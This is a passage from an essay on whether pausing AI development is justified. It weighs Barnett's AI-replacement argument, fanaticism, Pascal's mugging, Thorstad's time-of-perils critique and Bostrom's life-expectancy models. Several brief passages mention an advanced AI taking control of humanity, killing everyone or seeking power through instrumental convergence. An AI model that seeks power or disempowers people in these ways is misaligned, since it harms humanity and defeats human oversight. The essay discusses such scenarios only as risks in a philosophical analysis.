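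Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the climber has a simpler reason to turn back, which is that she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also doubt that we can defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect who those people will be. They imagine someone deciding when to have a child. If she has one in her twenties, the child's life will be a gamble and the child will grow up to dislike risk. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who will have a safe, satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk will favour her having had the other.

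Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's third objection applies even to someone as cautious as Pettigrew's argument requires. She can make a long miserable future less likely by working against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, and so make a mediocre or happy future more likely. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, that is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to cause extinction could also backfire. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of speeding up progress towards advanced AI, which might take control of humanity without killing everyone.

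So Pettigrew's argument is a poor reason to speed up AI, but it does mean that a cautious utilitarian can't judge a pause by its effect on survival alone. She also needs to know whether a pause would make permanent misery more likely, perhaps because enforcing it led to tyranny, or less likely, perhaps by preventing a hostile AI from taking over.

### An AI civilisation in place of a human one

In Barnett's "catastrophe of replacement", AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation of its own, which changes what counts as survival. In 2025 he used this possibility to argue that the usual case for delaying AI isn't really utilitarian.

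Barnett compares replacement by AI to the passing of generations, since everyone alive today will eventually die and other people will take over the world. A utilitarian is supposed to care about wellbeing, whatever kind of being has it, so he suspects that many pause advocates tacitly assume the human species is special. He doesn't deny that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, but it would need evidence that AI minds would create less value than humans, which he thinks pause advocates rarely produce.

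Let V be the value of a future that humans control, and let a be the value of an AI civilisation as a share of V (called u in the earlier version of Shapira's calculation). Avoiding replacement then gains (1 − a) × V. The table shows the gain from a pause that makes replacement one percentage point less likely and a human future one point more likely, with V at 10²⁶ dollars:

| Value of a | What the AI civilisation would be like | Gain from the pause, in dollars |
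|---|---|---|
| −1 | As bad as the human future is good | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 0 | Worthless | 10²⁴ |
| 0.9 | Nearly as good as the human future | 10²³ |
| 1 | Exactly as good | 0 |
| 1.1 | Slightly better | −10²³ |

If a is 0.9, the gain from the pause is only a tenth of what it would be if a were zero, but it is still astronomical. The pause might cost people alive today 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars. If it lasted ten years, it would also lose about 10¹⁷ dollars' worth of cosmic resources by Christiano's estimate. For these losses to outweigh the gain, a would have to be within about one ten-millionth of 1, or above it. (Shapira's threshold was 95% because he deducted a full 1% of V for delay.) So to defeat the appeal to the cosmic future, an AI civilisation would have to be practically as good as ours or better, not just of "comparable value".

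### Whether AI minds would be as good as ours

A few prominent people in AI seem to think that the future would be good even if AI replaced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

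Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the charge applies to them. They care about minds that run on transistors too, but they don't expect superintelligence to fill the universe with happy ones. In a parable by Soares, an AI turns whole galaxies into elaborate, endlessly varied puppet shows, with no audience and no puppet that feels anything. Such a civilisation might be as busy as ours, but its total welfare would be zero.

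Barnett replies that developers will not pick AI minds at random. They train AIs on human data and have strong commercial reasons to build ones that can plan and pursue goals. He expects many of these AIs to have complex preferences, and on his version of utilitarianism, satisfying those preferences has moral value. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that only feelings matter, because an AI might pursue a goal without feeling anything when it succeeds.

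He also argues that we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But not knowing whether a is above or below 1 doesn't make its expected value 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs would feel nothing and create nobody who feels anything, in which case a is 0. For a to average 1 overall, it would have to average 2 in the other half of cases. This is possible, since digital minds might be happier than humans or need fewer resources, but our ignorance is no reason to expect it.

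Pause advocates can't assume that a is below 1 either, because humans might waste most of their future. If humans achieved only 5% of the possible value and an AI civilisation achieved 6%, a would be 1.2. A pause could give researchers time to find out what advanced AIs want, but Barnett points out that people mostly want a pause so that they can align AI with human interests. If AIs would otherwise have made better use of the universe, a successful pause would prevent that.

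Barnett thinks that 51-to-49 odds in favour of a pause are not enough reason to commit to one. But an expected-value calculation can strongly favour a pause at those odds. If there is a 51% chance that a is 0.9 and a 49% chance that it is 1.1, the average is 0.998. Lowering the chance of replacement by one percentage point is then worth 2 × 10²¹ dollars, about 20,000 times the losses from a ten-year delay. If the two percentages were reversed, the same pause would lose that amount. An accelerationist or pause advocate who relies on the size of the future has to accept both results.

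### Preferring humans

A pause advocate could say that she prefers humans. Several people gave Barnett this answer. One said he cared about what humans value, which an AI was unlikely to share. Another pointed out that people alive today want humanity to continue, while AIs that don't exist yet don't want anything.

Barnett accepts that people may have such preferences but denies that they are impartial. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in these arguments to see whether they still sound fair. He also doubts that people care very much about the species. He imagines that everyone could have either 100 years in a utopia, followed by a painless death and replacement by conscious aliens, or two years of hell, followed by a painful death and replacement by other humans. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but this shows only that they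 care more about a century of happiness than about who comes next. They might still choose human successors if the options were otherwise equal.

Preferring humans is a good reason to oppose their replacement, but it may not make the stakes astronomical. Handfield, in *A good exit*, argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, these reasons are as strong as the attachments, such as a longing for grandchildren, and they don't grow in proportion to the number of people who might one day live, even if the Virgo Supercluster has room for 10²³ of them.

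## Whether huge numbers can justify any conclusion

Unlike a longing for grandchildren, the expected value of the future grows with the size of the universe. If there is no limit to how valuable a future can be, someone who goes by expected value will accept any sacrifice for even the smallest chance of a good enough one. Many people think this discredits appeals to the cosmic future by either side.

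### Fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who goes by expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is more than v ÷ ε.

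Suppose again that a long pause costs people alive today 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars, because they all die before they receive the benefits of AI. If V is 10²⁶ dollars, the pause is worth that cost if it raises the chance of a good future by one in ten billion. If V is 10³⁶ dollars, an increase of one in 10²⁰ is enough. An accelerationist can use the same reasoning to justify any harm to people alive today if it slightly lowers the chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI.

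Wilkinson's example is a choice between two charities. With $2,000, the first would buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria. The second would study how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, minds run on positronium could live happily forever. The donation might have only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, but the research still has a higher expected value than the bednets, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people.

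### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* reaches a similar result with finite numbers. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very fast growth. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it.

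Almost everyone would keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky couldn't find a rule that justifies this. A standard way of formalising Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. The stranger's number takes only a few symbols to write, so adding victims to the threat barely lengthens the description. The probability therefore falls far more slowly than the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would hand over the money, or give up the Earth, if somebody made the threat as a joke.

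Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He first promises to come back the next day with double its contents, and when Pascal refuses, he offers ten times as much as the wallet holds. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep this promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to two thousand times. Pascal replies that he now trusts the mugger much less. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him a thousand quadrillion happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet because the offer is worth a hundred happy days in expectation.

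Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with ideas from the literature on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the rest of the story one in a million. If humanity survives, ten quadrillion people may yet live, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still a lot for the price of a pint.

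### Rival gods and rival futures

The usual answer to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. One might punish people who worship a different god, and another might admit only atheists to heaven. If each promises an infinite reward, belief has no advantage over unbelief.

The argument that opposing possibilities cancel out works less well when the prizes are finite. Yudkowsky points out that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, any small difference will decide the matter, because it is multiplied by an enormous number. Balfour's Pascal faces this problem when choosing between two shops. Driving to one takes him past an embassy, where he might crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. But that shop has soothing blue packaging, and by keeping it in business he might calm some future politician who shops there. He can invent a disaster for either choice,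 but has no reason to think the two are equally likely.

When accelerationists and pause advocates use the same V, its size favours neither of them. However, either side can bring in another future that is less likely but far larger. Suppose they take turns, and each claims that a pause would change the chance of reaching the new future by one percentage point:

| Who makes the claim | Value of the future, in dollars | Chance that such a future is possible | Expected gain from a pause, in dollars |
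|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocate | 10²⁶ | Taken as certain | 10²⁴ |
| Accelerationist | 10⁴⁰ | One in a million | −10³² |
| Pause advocate | 10⁶⁰ | One in a trillion | 10⁴⁶ |
| Accelerationist | 10⁸⁰ | One in 10¹⁸ | −10⁶⁰ |

Each claim outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so whoever made the latest claim is ahead. If the list of claims never ends, the total never converges, and expected value can't be used to decide between the two sides.

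The pause advocate could answer the second claim by saying that a pause might just as easily make the 10⁴⁰-dollar future more likely. But nobody could defend a difference as small as 0.0001% in these odds, and if the accelerationist has a 50.0001% chance of being right about the direction of the effect, the two possibilities don't fully cancel. The remaining expected loss is 2 × 10²⁶ dollars, two hundred times the gain that the pause advocate started with.

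A 2026 satire by philp on the Effective Altruism Forum extends the argument from huge stakes to infinite ones. It starts from an idea of the physicist Freeman Dyson's, which Wilkinson's positronium example also draws on. As the universe cools, digital minds could think more slowly and hibernate for longer, so that a finite store of energy might last them forever. If so, philp reasons, any act with some chance of reducing existential risk has infinite expected value. That would justify buying a £4 oat latte to stay alert while writing a forum post, flying business class to be fresher for a biosecurity conference, and buying a second monitor.

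If the latte has infinite expected value, so does tap water, since it also has some chance of helping to bring about an infinite future. By the same reasoning, a pause with a 90% chance of leading to an infinite future is no better than one with a 1% chance, because both have infinite expected value. We could add a rule to choose whichever option has the higher chance of an infinite future, but then everything else, including the lives of everyone on Earth, would matter only when those chances were equal.

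### Shrinking the value

The bidding would stop if the future couldn't be worth nearly so much. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it may not be, at least for people who think humanity is in great danger. He begins with a model of Toby Ord's in which each century humanity survives has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

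v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + … = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century and, on average, four more when r is 20%, which makes five, or v ÷ r. So the policy is worth

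f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk, because r cancels out. When the risk is higher, the policy removes more danger, but something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. If r is 20%, even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

Each century could become more valuable as humanity spreads through space. If settlers travelled outwards in every direction at a steady speed, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 of today's centuries if the risk in every century is 20%, and 75 billion if it is 0.02%. But people who expect great danger in every century can't also expect humanity to settle much of space. Light takes about a thousand centuries to cross the Milky Way, and with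 a 20% risk each century, humanity's chance of surviving that long is about one in 10⁹⁷.

To believe in both a high risk now and an astronomical future, it helps to accept the time of perils hypothesis. According to this idea, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and S the expected value of the future once they are over. Halving this century's risk, or cutting it by any other fraction f, is then worth

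f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

If this is the only dangerous century and later risk is 0.1%, S is 999v. Halving a 20% risk is then worth 0.1v + 99.9v, or 100 centuries instead of half of one. The table gives the value of halving it, in centuries, for other assumptions:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
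|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 0.5 |

So the danger must be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does on Saturday, so she might as well enjoy the day.

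Even a thousand centuries is short by cosmic standards. To last a billion years on average, a civilisation needs a risk per century of about one in ten million. A pause advocate who thinks new technologies will always be dangerous therefore can't say that an AI catastrophe would deprive us of a billion years, because something else would soon have destroyed us anyway. The accelerationist who fears a permanent halt has the same problem. If a civilisation with advanced AI also faced a 20% risk every century, we would lose only about four centuries of that civilisation by never building AI.

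Thorstad considers three reasons to expect lasting safety and finds none of them convincing:

- **Humanity may become wiser.** Countries might learn to act together, for example. But several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so a government that cared about all of humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. That might persuade it to take existential risk more seriously, but Thorstad doesn't think it would reduce the risk nearly enough.
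- **Richer societies may buy more safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which people care less about extra consumption as they become richer, so they spend more on preventing disasters. However, in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who expect a catastrophe fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.
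- **Humanity may settle other planets.** This would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all such natural risks at one in ten thousand this century and total existential risk at one in six. A superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would hardly struggle with a colony on Mars.

He leaves out the reason most important to the AI debate, that AI itself might end the danger. A superintelligence under human control might prevent wars and engineered plagues for as long as civilisation lasted. Both sides can use this version of the hypothesis. But an authority that could prevent every catastrophe for a billion years could also impose a permanent dictatorship.

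The stakes can also be enormous without assuming a time of perils. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, a single star could power 10²⁵ simulated people, about 10¹⁵ times the number of people alive now. If superintelligence created that population around the Sun within a century, even four more centuries would be worth about 4 × 10¹⁵ centuries at today's population. This argument works only if simulated people's lives count and the population can grow faster than it ever has.

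Someone unsure about the time of perils can't ignore it, either. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a version in which only this century is dangerous and the risk afterwards is one in ten million per century. Halving this century's 20% risk is then worth about 10,000 centuries in expectation. To get that figure back down to about half a century, she would have to put the chance below one in a million. Thorstad's model gives her a good reason to expect a short future, but a small chance of a very long one can still dominate the calculation.

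### Shrinking the probability

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal was right to believe the mugger less when the mugger raised his offer. The mugging fails if the probability that the mugger will deliver always falls at least as fast as the prize grows, because a larger prize then doesn't raise the offer's expected value.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to expect this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If a great many people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to the rest, so you are very unlikely to be one of them. The more lives someone says depend on you, the less likely the claim is to be true. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty".

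If the Virgo Supercluster held 10²³ people for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10³⁰ lives. Only about 10¹⁰ of those people are alive now, so the chance of finding ourselves among the few who come first and choose for the rest would start at about one in 10²⁰. Multiplying the 10³⁰ lives by that chance reduces the expected stake to about ten billion lives, roughly as many as are already at risk on Earth.

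Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can also make us dismiss claims that are probable enough to act on. Someone who applied it strictly would have to be almost certain that humanity will never settle space, no matter what she learned about rockets or how few signs of alien life she found. Yet we do seem to live early in the history of a civilisation that could spread. But if evidence can overcome the penalty, accelerationists and pause advocates can go back to arguing about large numbers.

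Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in 2011. He advised donors not to take a rough estimate of a charity's impact at face value, but to combine it with what they already know about how much good charities usually do. Suppose these effects follow a bell curve around zero with a typical size of 1, and a charity claims an effect of X, with a typical error as large as X itself. Combining the two in the standard way gives an expected effect of

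X ÷ (1 + X²)

A claimed effect of 1 shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of a million to about a millionth. Past a certain point, a charity that makes bigger claims without better evidence should receive less money.

Karnofsky objected to charities that give no good reason to think their plans will work and rely instead on how much good they would do if they succeeded. He did not dismiss all work on existential risk. It is fair to object in the same way to accelerationists who say that a short delay might lose us the galaxy but can't explain how.

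But the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On a bell curve, an effect a hundred times the usual size is almost impossible, yet the people who eradicated smallpox surely had one. A curve that allows for rare successes like theirs discounts large claims less, so a mugger's argument may work again if he names a large enough number.

### Changing the rule

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to escape this problem by giving up expected value. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less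 than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

Each trade looked good, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. You can be reckless and accept the whole series, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. You can be timid and at some point refuse a tiny extra risk, however much the devil offers. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must do at least one of these.

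The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose someone thinks that no future could be worth more than a thousand times the 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars at which we valued everyone alive today. If a pause raises the chance of the best future by one percentage point, it gains 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars and is worth having even if everyone now alive dies waiting. If it raises that chance by only one in a million, it gains 8 × 10¹² dollars, a thousandth of the value of those lives. Because the ceiling is fixed, neither accelerationists nor pause advocates can change these results by assuming a bigger universe.

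However, a ceiling makes our decisions depend on events that have nothing to do with us. If the universe already contained enough happy lives to bring its value close to the ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing. Whether to pause AI could depend on how many happy aliens lived in galaxies we will never see. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even less plausible than a ceiling, because another year of agony doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it. But someone with a ceiling and no floor could still give in to a mugger who makes threats.

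One could instead ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in 1714. But almost any event is unlikely if we describe it in enough detail. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone can be divided into trillions of scenarios that specify which company built it and on which day, and each scenario might be improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only both extremes, except to break ties.

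That version is still timid, and they have an argument against every timid theory. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. It would obviously be better if a win saved 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. A second improvement of the same kind makes the prize 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After a thousand such steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. A timid theory may say that this is no better than the original raffle, although every step multiplied the usual prize by ten and risked at most one life.

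Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism. He knows how odd this seems, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about chances as small as one in a trillion, because people misjudge even a 1% risk. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

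Bradley Monton objects that each of us lives only once. Following expected value works if you can repeat a gamble often enough for the wins to outweigh the losses, but nobody lives long enough to do that when the odds are one in a trillion. Wilkinson thinks this is a reasonable point about how to run your own life, but the fate of the world depends on the choices of many people, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed. This is less reassuring when the gamble is whether to build superintelligence, since humanity may not get to repeat it.

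Philosophers are still arguing about Wilkinson's other reasons. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the claim that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events affect her choices, and he later raised objections to it. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers them. (The name comes from the thought that your choice between two charities shouldn't depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.)

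Fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, so she would have to take philp's latte seriously. They also argue that if you deal with uncertainty about ethics by maximising expected utility, a reckless theory will determine what you do even if you think it has only a 1% chance of being right, because the stakes it assigns to long shots are so large.

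### Whether the pause debate is a mugging

Some critics think AI safety campaigners are asking us to pay Pascal's mugger. One writes in *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* that a billion-dollar political campaign about Pascal's original wager might at least be more honest.

Yudkowsky's reply is in the title of his post *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. If your house has a 10% chance of burning down this year, it makes sense to buy insurance, and this isn't a Pascal's mugging just because the house is very expensive. A writer interviewing people in AI safety for the magazine *Asterisk* asked how likely human extinction was within ten years. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was so large that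 the low probability didn't matter.

These figures may be much too high. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a common argument for them, that an advanced AI would try to take power from us because power would help it achieve almost any goal. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he won't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks nobody has shown that AIs would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. If he is right, campaigners have overestimated the danger, but they would be fanatical only if they accepted his argument, cut their estimate to one in a trillion, and carried on as before because the galaxy could hold so many people.

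*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* warns against assuming that someone who worries about AI but puts the risk at only one in a thousand must have fallen for Pascal's wager. Other things being equal, a one-in-a-thousand risk is a hundred times less important than a one-in-ten risk, but people deal sensibly with one-in-a-thousand risks all the time.

However, even if the risk of extinction is high, one person may be able to do little about it. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a treaty by one in ten thousand, and the treaty would raise the chance of a good future by one percentage point. The campaign then raises the chance of a good future by one in a million. If V is 10²⁶ dollars, this is worth 10²⁰ dollars, or about a million times the world's annual output. By this reasoning, almost any amount of money would be worth spending on the campaign, and the mugger used the same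 reasoning to get the wallet.

Yudkowsky thinks the comparison still fails, because in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each contribution almost certainly makes no difference. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point about problems on which people have a serious collective effect. Suppose ten thousand campaigns like this one would make the treaty nearly certain. If every campaigner stayed home because her own effect was only one in a million, humanity would lose a full percentage point. We can therefore ask whether the combined effort would make a noticeable difference. Buying pints for strangers fails this test, because ten thousand pints wouldn't do any more to stop an imaginary plague than one would.

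This helps less if nobody else is going to campaign, because one person acting alone has only her own one-in-a-million chance to consider. She also needs a reason to think the campaign is more likely to help the treaty than to hurt it.

### Uses of the appeal that survive

The appeal to the cosmic future isn't fanatical when the change in probability is large enough to investigate. A pause advocate might say that a treaty would raise the chance of a good future from 50% to 51%, and an accelerationist might reply that the treaty has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Either could be badly wrong, but they can argue about moratoriums, computer prices and the progress of safety research. If they also have good reason to think the time of perils will end, they can use the size of the future to explain why a one-point change outweighs some very large losses. The appeal also remains a reason to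 contribute to such a joint effort, even if your own share is a millionth.

An argument from huge stakes fails when the value at stake, V, has to make up for a probability that nobody can estimate. An accelerationist could say that a 60-day wait before using a new model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to permanent stagnation. A pause advocate could say that a routine update to a chatbot has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone. If V is 10²⁶ dollars, each argument implies an expected loss of 10¹⁴ dollars, about a year of the world's output. But neither person could explain why the chance isn't a thousand times smaller, or why the opposite choice doesn't carry a greater one. We can reject both arguments without deciding whether fanaticism is true, because even a fanatic needs some reason to think that one tiny probability is larger than another.

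There is no sharp line between these cases. Suppose careful research showed that a whole treaty, not just one campaign for it, would improve humanity's chances by exactly one in a million but would leave people alive today much worse off. Wilkinson would accept the treaty if V were large enough. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit might refuse it, even if they agreed with Wilkinson about every fact.

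## What the cosmic future adds to a case based on people alive today

Someone who cares only about people alive today would reject a treaty that made those people much worse off for a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chances. They might still want to pause AI, since a catastrophe could kill those people. We can find out how much of the pause debate depends on the cosmic future by counting only people alive today and seeing which conclusions change.

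### A threshold in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom. That makes 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would put an end to these deaths but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If we wait a year, 0.75% of people die in the meantime and the other 99.25% face whatever risk remains. Waiting therefore costs fewer lives in expectation if

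0.75% + 99.25% × r < 10%

where r is the risk a year from now. This is true if r is below about 9.3%, so the year has to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

The threshold depends on how dangerous a launch would be today:

| Risk if launched now | Cut needed to justify a one-year delay | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
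| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

If the risk is already below 0.75%, no one-year delay is worthwhile, because more people would die during the year than AI would kill in expectation.

If we include the cosmic future again, with V at 10²⁶ dollars and each life at a million dollars, a year's deaths cost about 6 × 10¹³ dollars, which is negligible next to V. Christiano estimates that a year's delay also loses about one ten-billionth of V. So by the general inequality, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about one in ten billion.

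Counting the cosmic future therefore changes the verdict only if the delay would cut the risk by more than one in ten billion but less than 0.7 percentage points. Suppose it would cut the risk from 10% to 9.8%. Launching now leads to 820 million expected deaths. Waiting leads to about 860 million, with 62 million during the year and 798 million from the remaining risk. Someone who counts only present lives should launch, while someone who counts the cosmic future should wait, because a 0.2-point cut in risk is worth 0.2% of V, or 2 × 10²³ dollars. If the delay would cut the risk to 9%, both should wait. If it would raise the risk, perhaps by letting a careless rival get ahead, both should launch.

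Longer delays have to reduce the risk by much more. At a steady death rate of 0.75% a year, a ten-year delay must bring the risk down from 10% to below 3%. A delay of 14 years or more can't be worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk, because over a tenth of the people now alive would have died by then. The true limit is shorter, since people alive today will die at a faster rate as they get older.

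The model ignores the time that even a superintelligence would need to test treatments and get them to patients, and the possibility that it might never prevent every accident. If AI prevented only a third of deaths, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall to a little over 0.2 points. The model also counts lives rather than years of life. A 90-year-old who dies waiting loses centuries if AI could have made her young again, but perhaps only a few months if it could only have cured her pneumonia. The model also leaves out the suffering that AI might relieve and the chance that a war or pandemic kills people during the delay, both of which would raise the threshold.

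### Bostrom's risky operation

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom builds a more detailed version of this calculation. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than the common one to Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play, because everyone now alive will die sooner or later if medicine doesn't improve.

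His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

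(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. With a smaller benefit, people should accept less risk. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

A commenter took the model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that saying so would be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises under its assumptions, and it leaves out other important matters, such as who gets the benefits and whether the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fortieth.

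The 97% figure is also easy to misuse in the pause debate, because it compares launching superintelligence with never building it, and few pause advocates propose never building it. At a 50% risk, launching now gives people an average of 700 years of life, far better than the 40 they would have without superintelligence. But waiting a year would be better still if it cut the risk to 49%.

Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and s the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. To maximise life expectancy, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

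(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death at 2.5% before superintelligence (m₀) and about 0.07% after it (m₁). If research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the rate of safety progress (s) is about 0.105, and the formula favors launching once the risk falls to 18.6%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months.

However, 2.5% is more than three times the share of people who die each year. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, as if people's chance of dying didn't rise with age. This exaggerates the number of deaths in the first few years of a delay, which are the years that matter most when choosing between a short pause and none. With the current death rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the same example is about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population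 aged, but the best wait would still be several years rather than eight months.

Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the wait grows from eight months to about two and a half years on Bostrom's figures, because extra centuries lose most of their appeal. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best, because waiting postpones that better life. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, so Bostrom gives additional years less value the more of them a person already has, which lengthens the wait again.

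Bostrom's fuller models drop the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to experiment on. This might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. In these models, it is often best to pause for a few months or years just after the system exists, and sometimes to hurry beforehand to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

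He also considers a version in which researchers can test the system but don't know how dangerous it is. If the remaining risk is 30%, each test has a 30% chance of giving a warning. Developers do better by responding to the results than by fixing a launch date in advance, since they can launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing.

An accelerationist could quote the first half of Bostrom's slogan, and a pause advocate could quote the second. His advice assumes that safety research will speed up greatly near the end of development, and that companies racing each other will then be willing to stop. He admits that today's leader is only a few months ahead. He also says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a pause might do harm.

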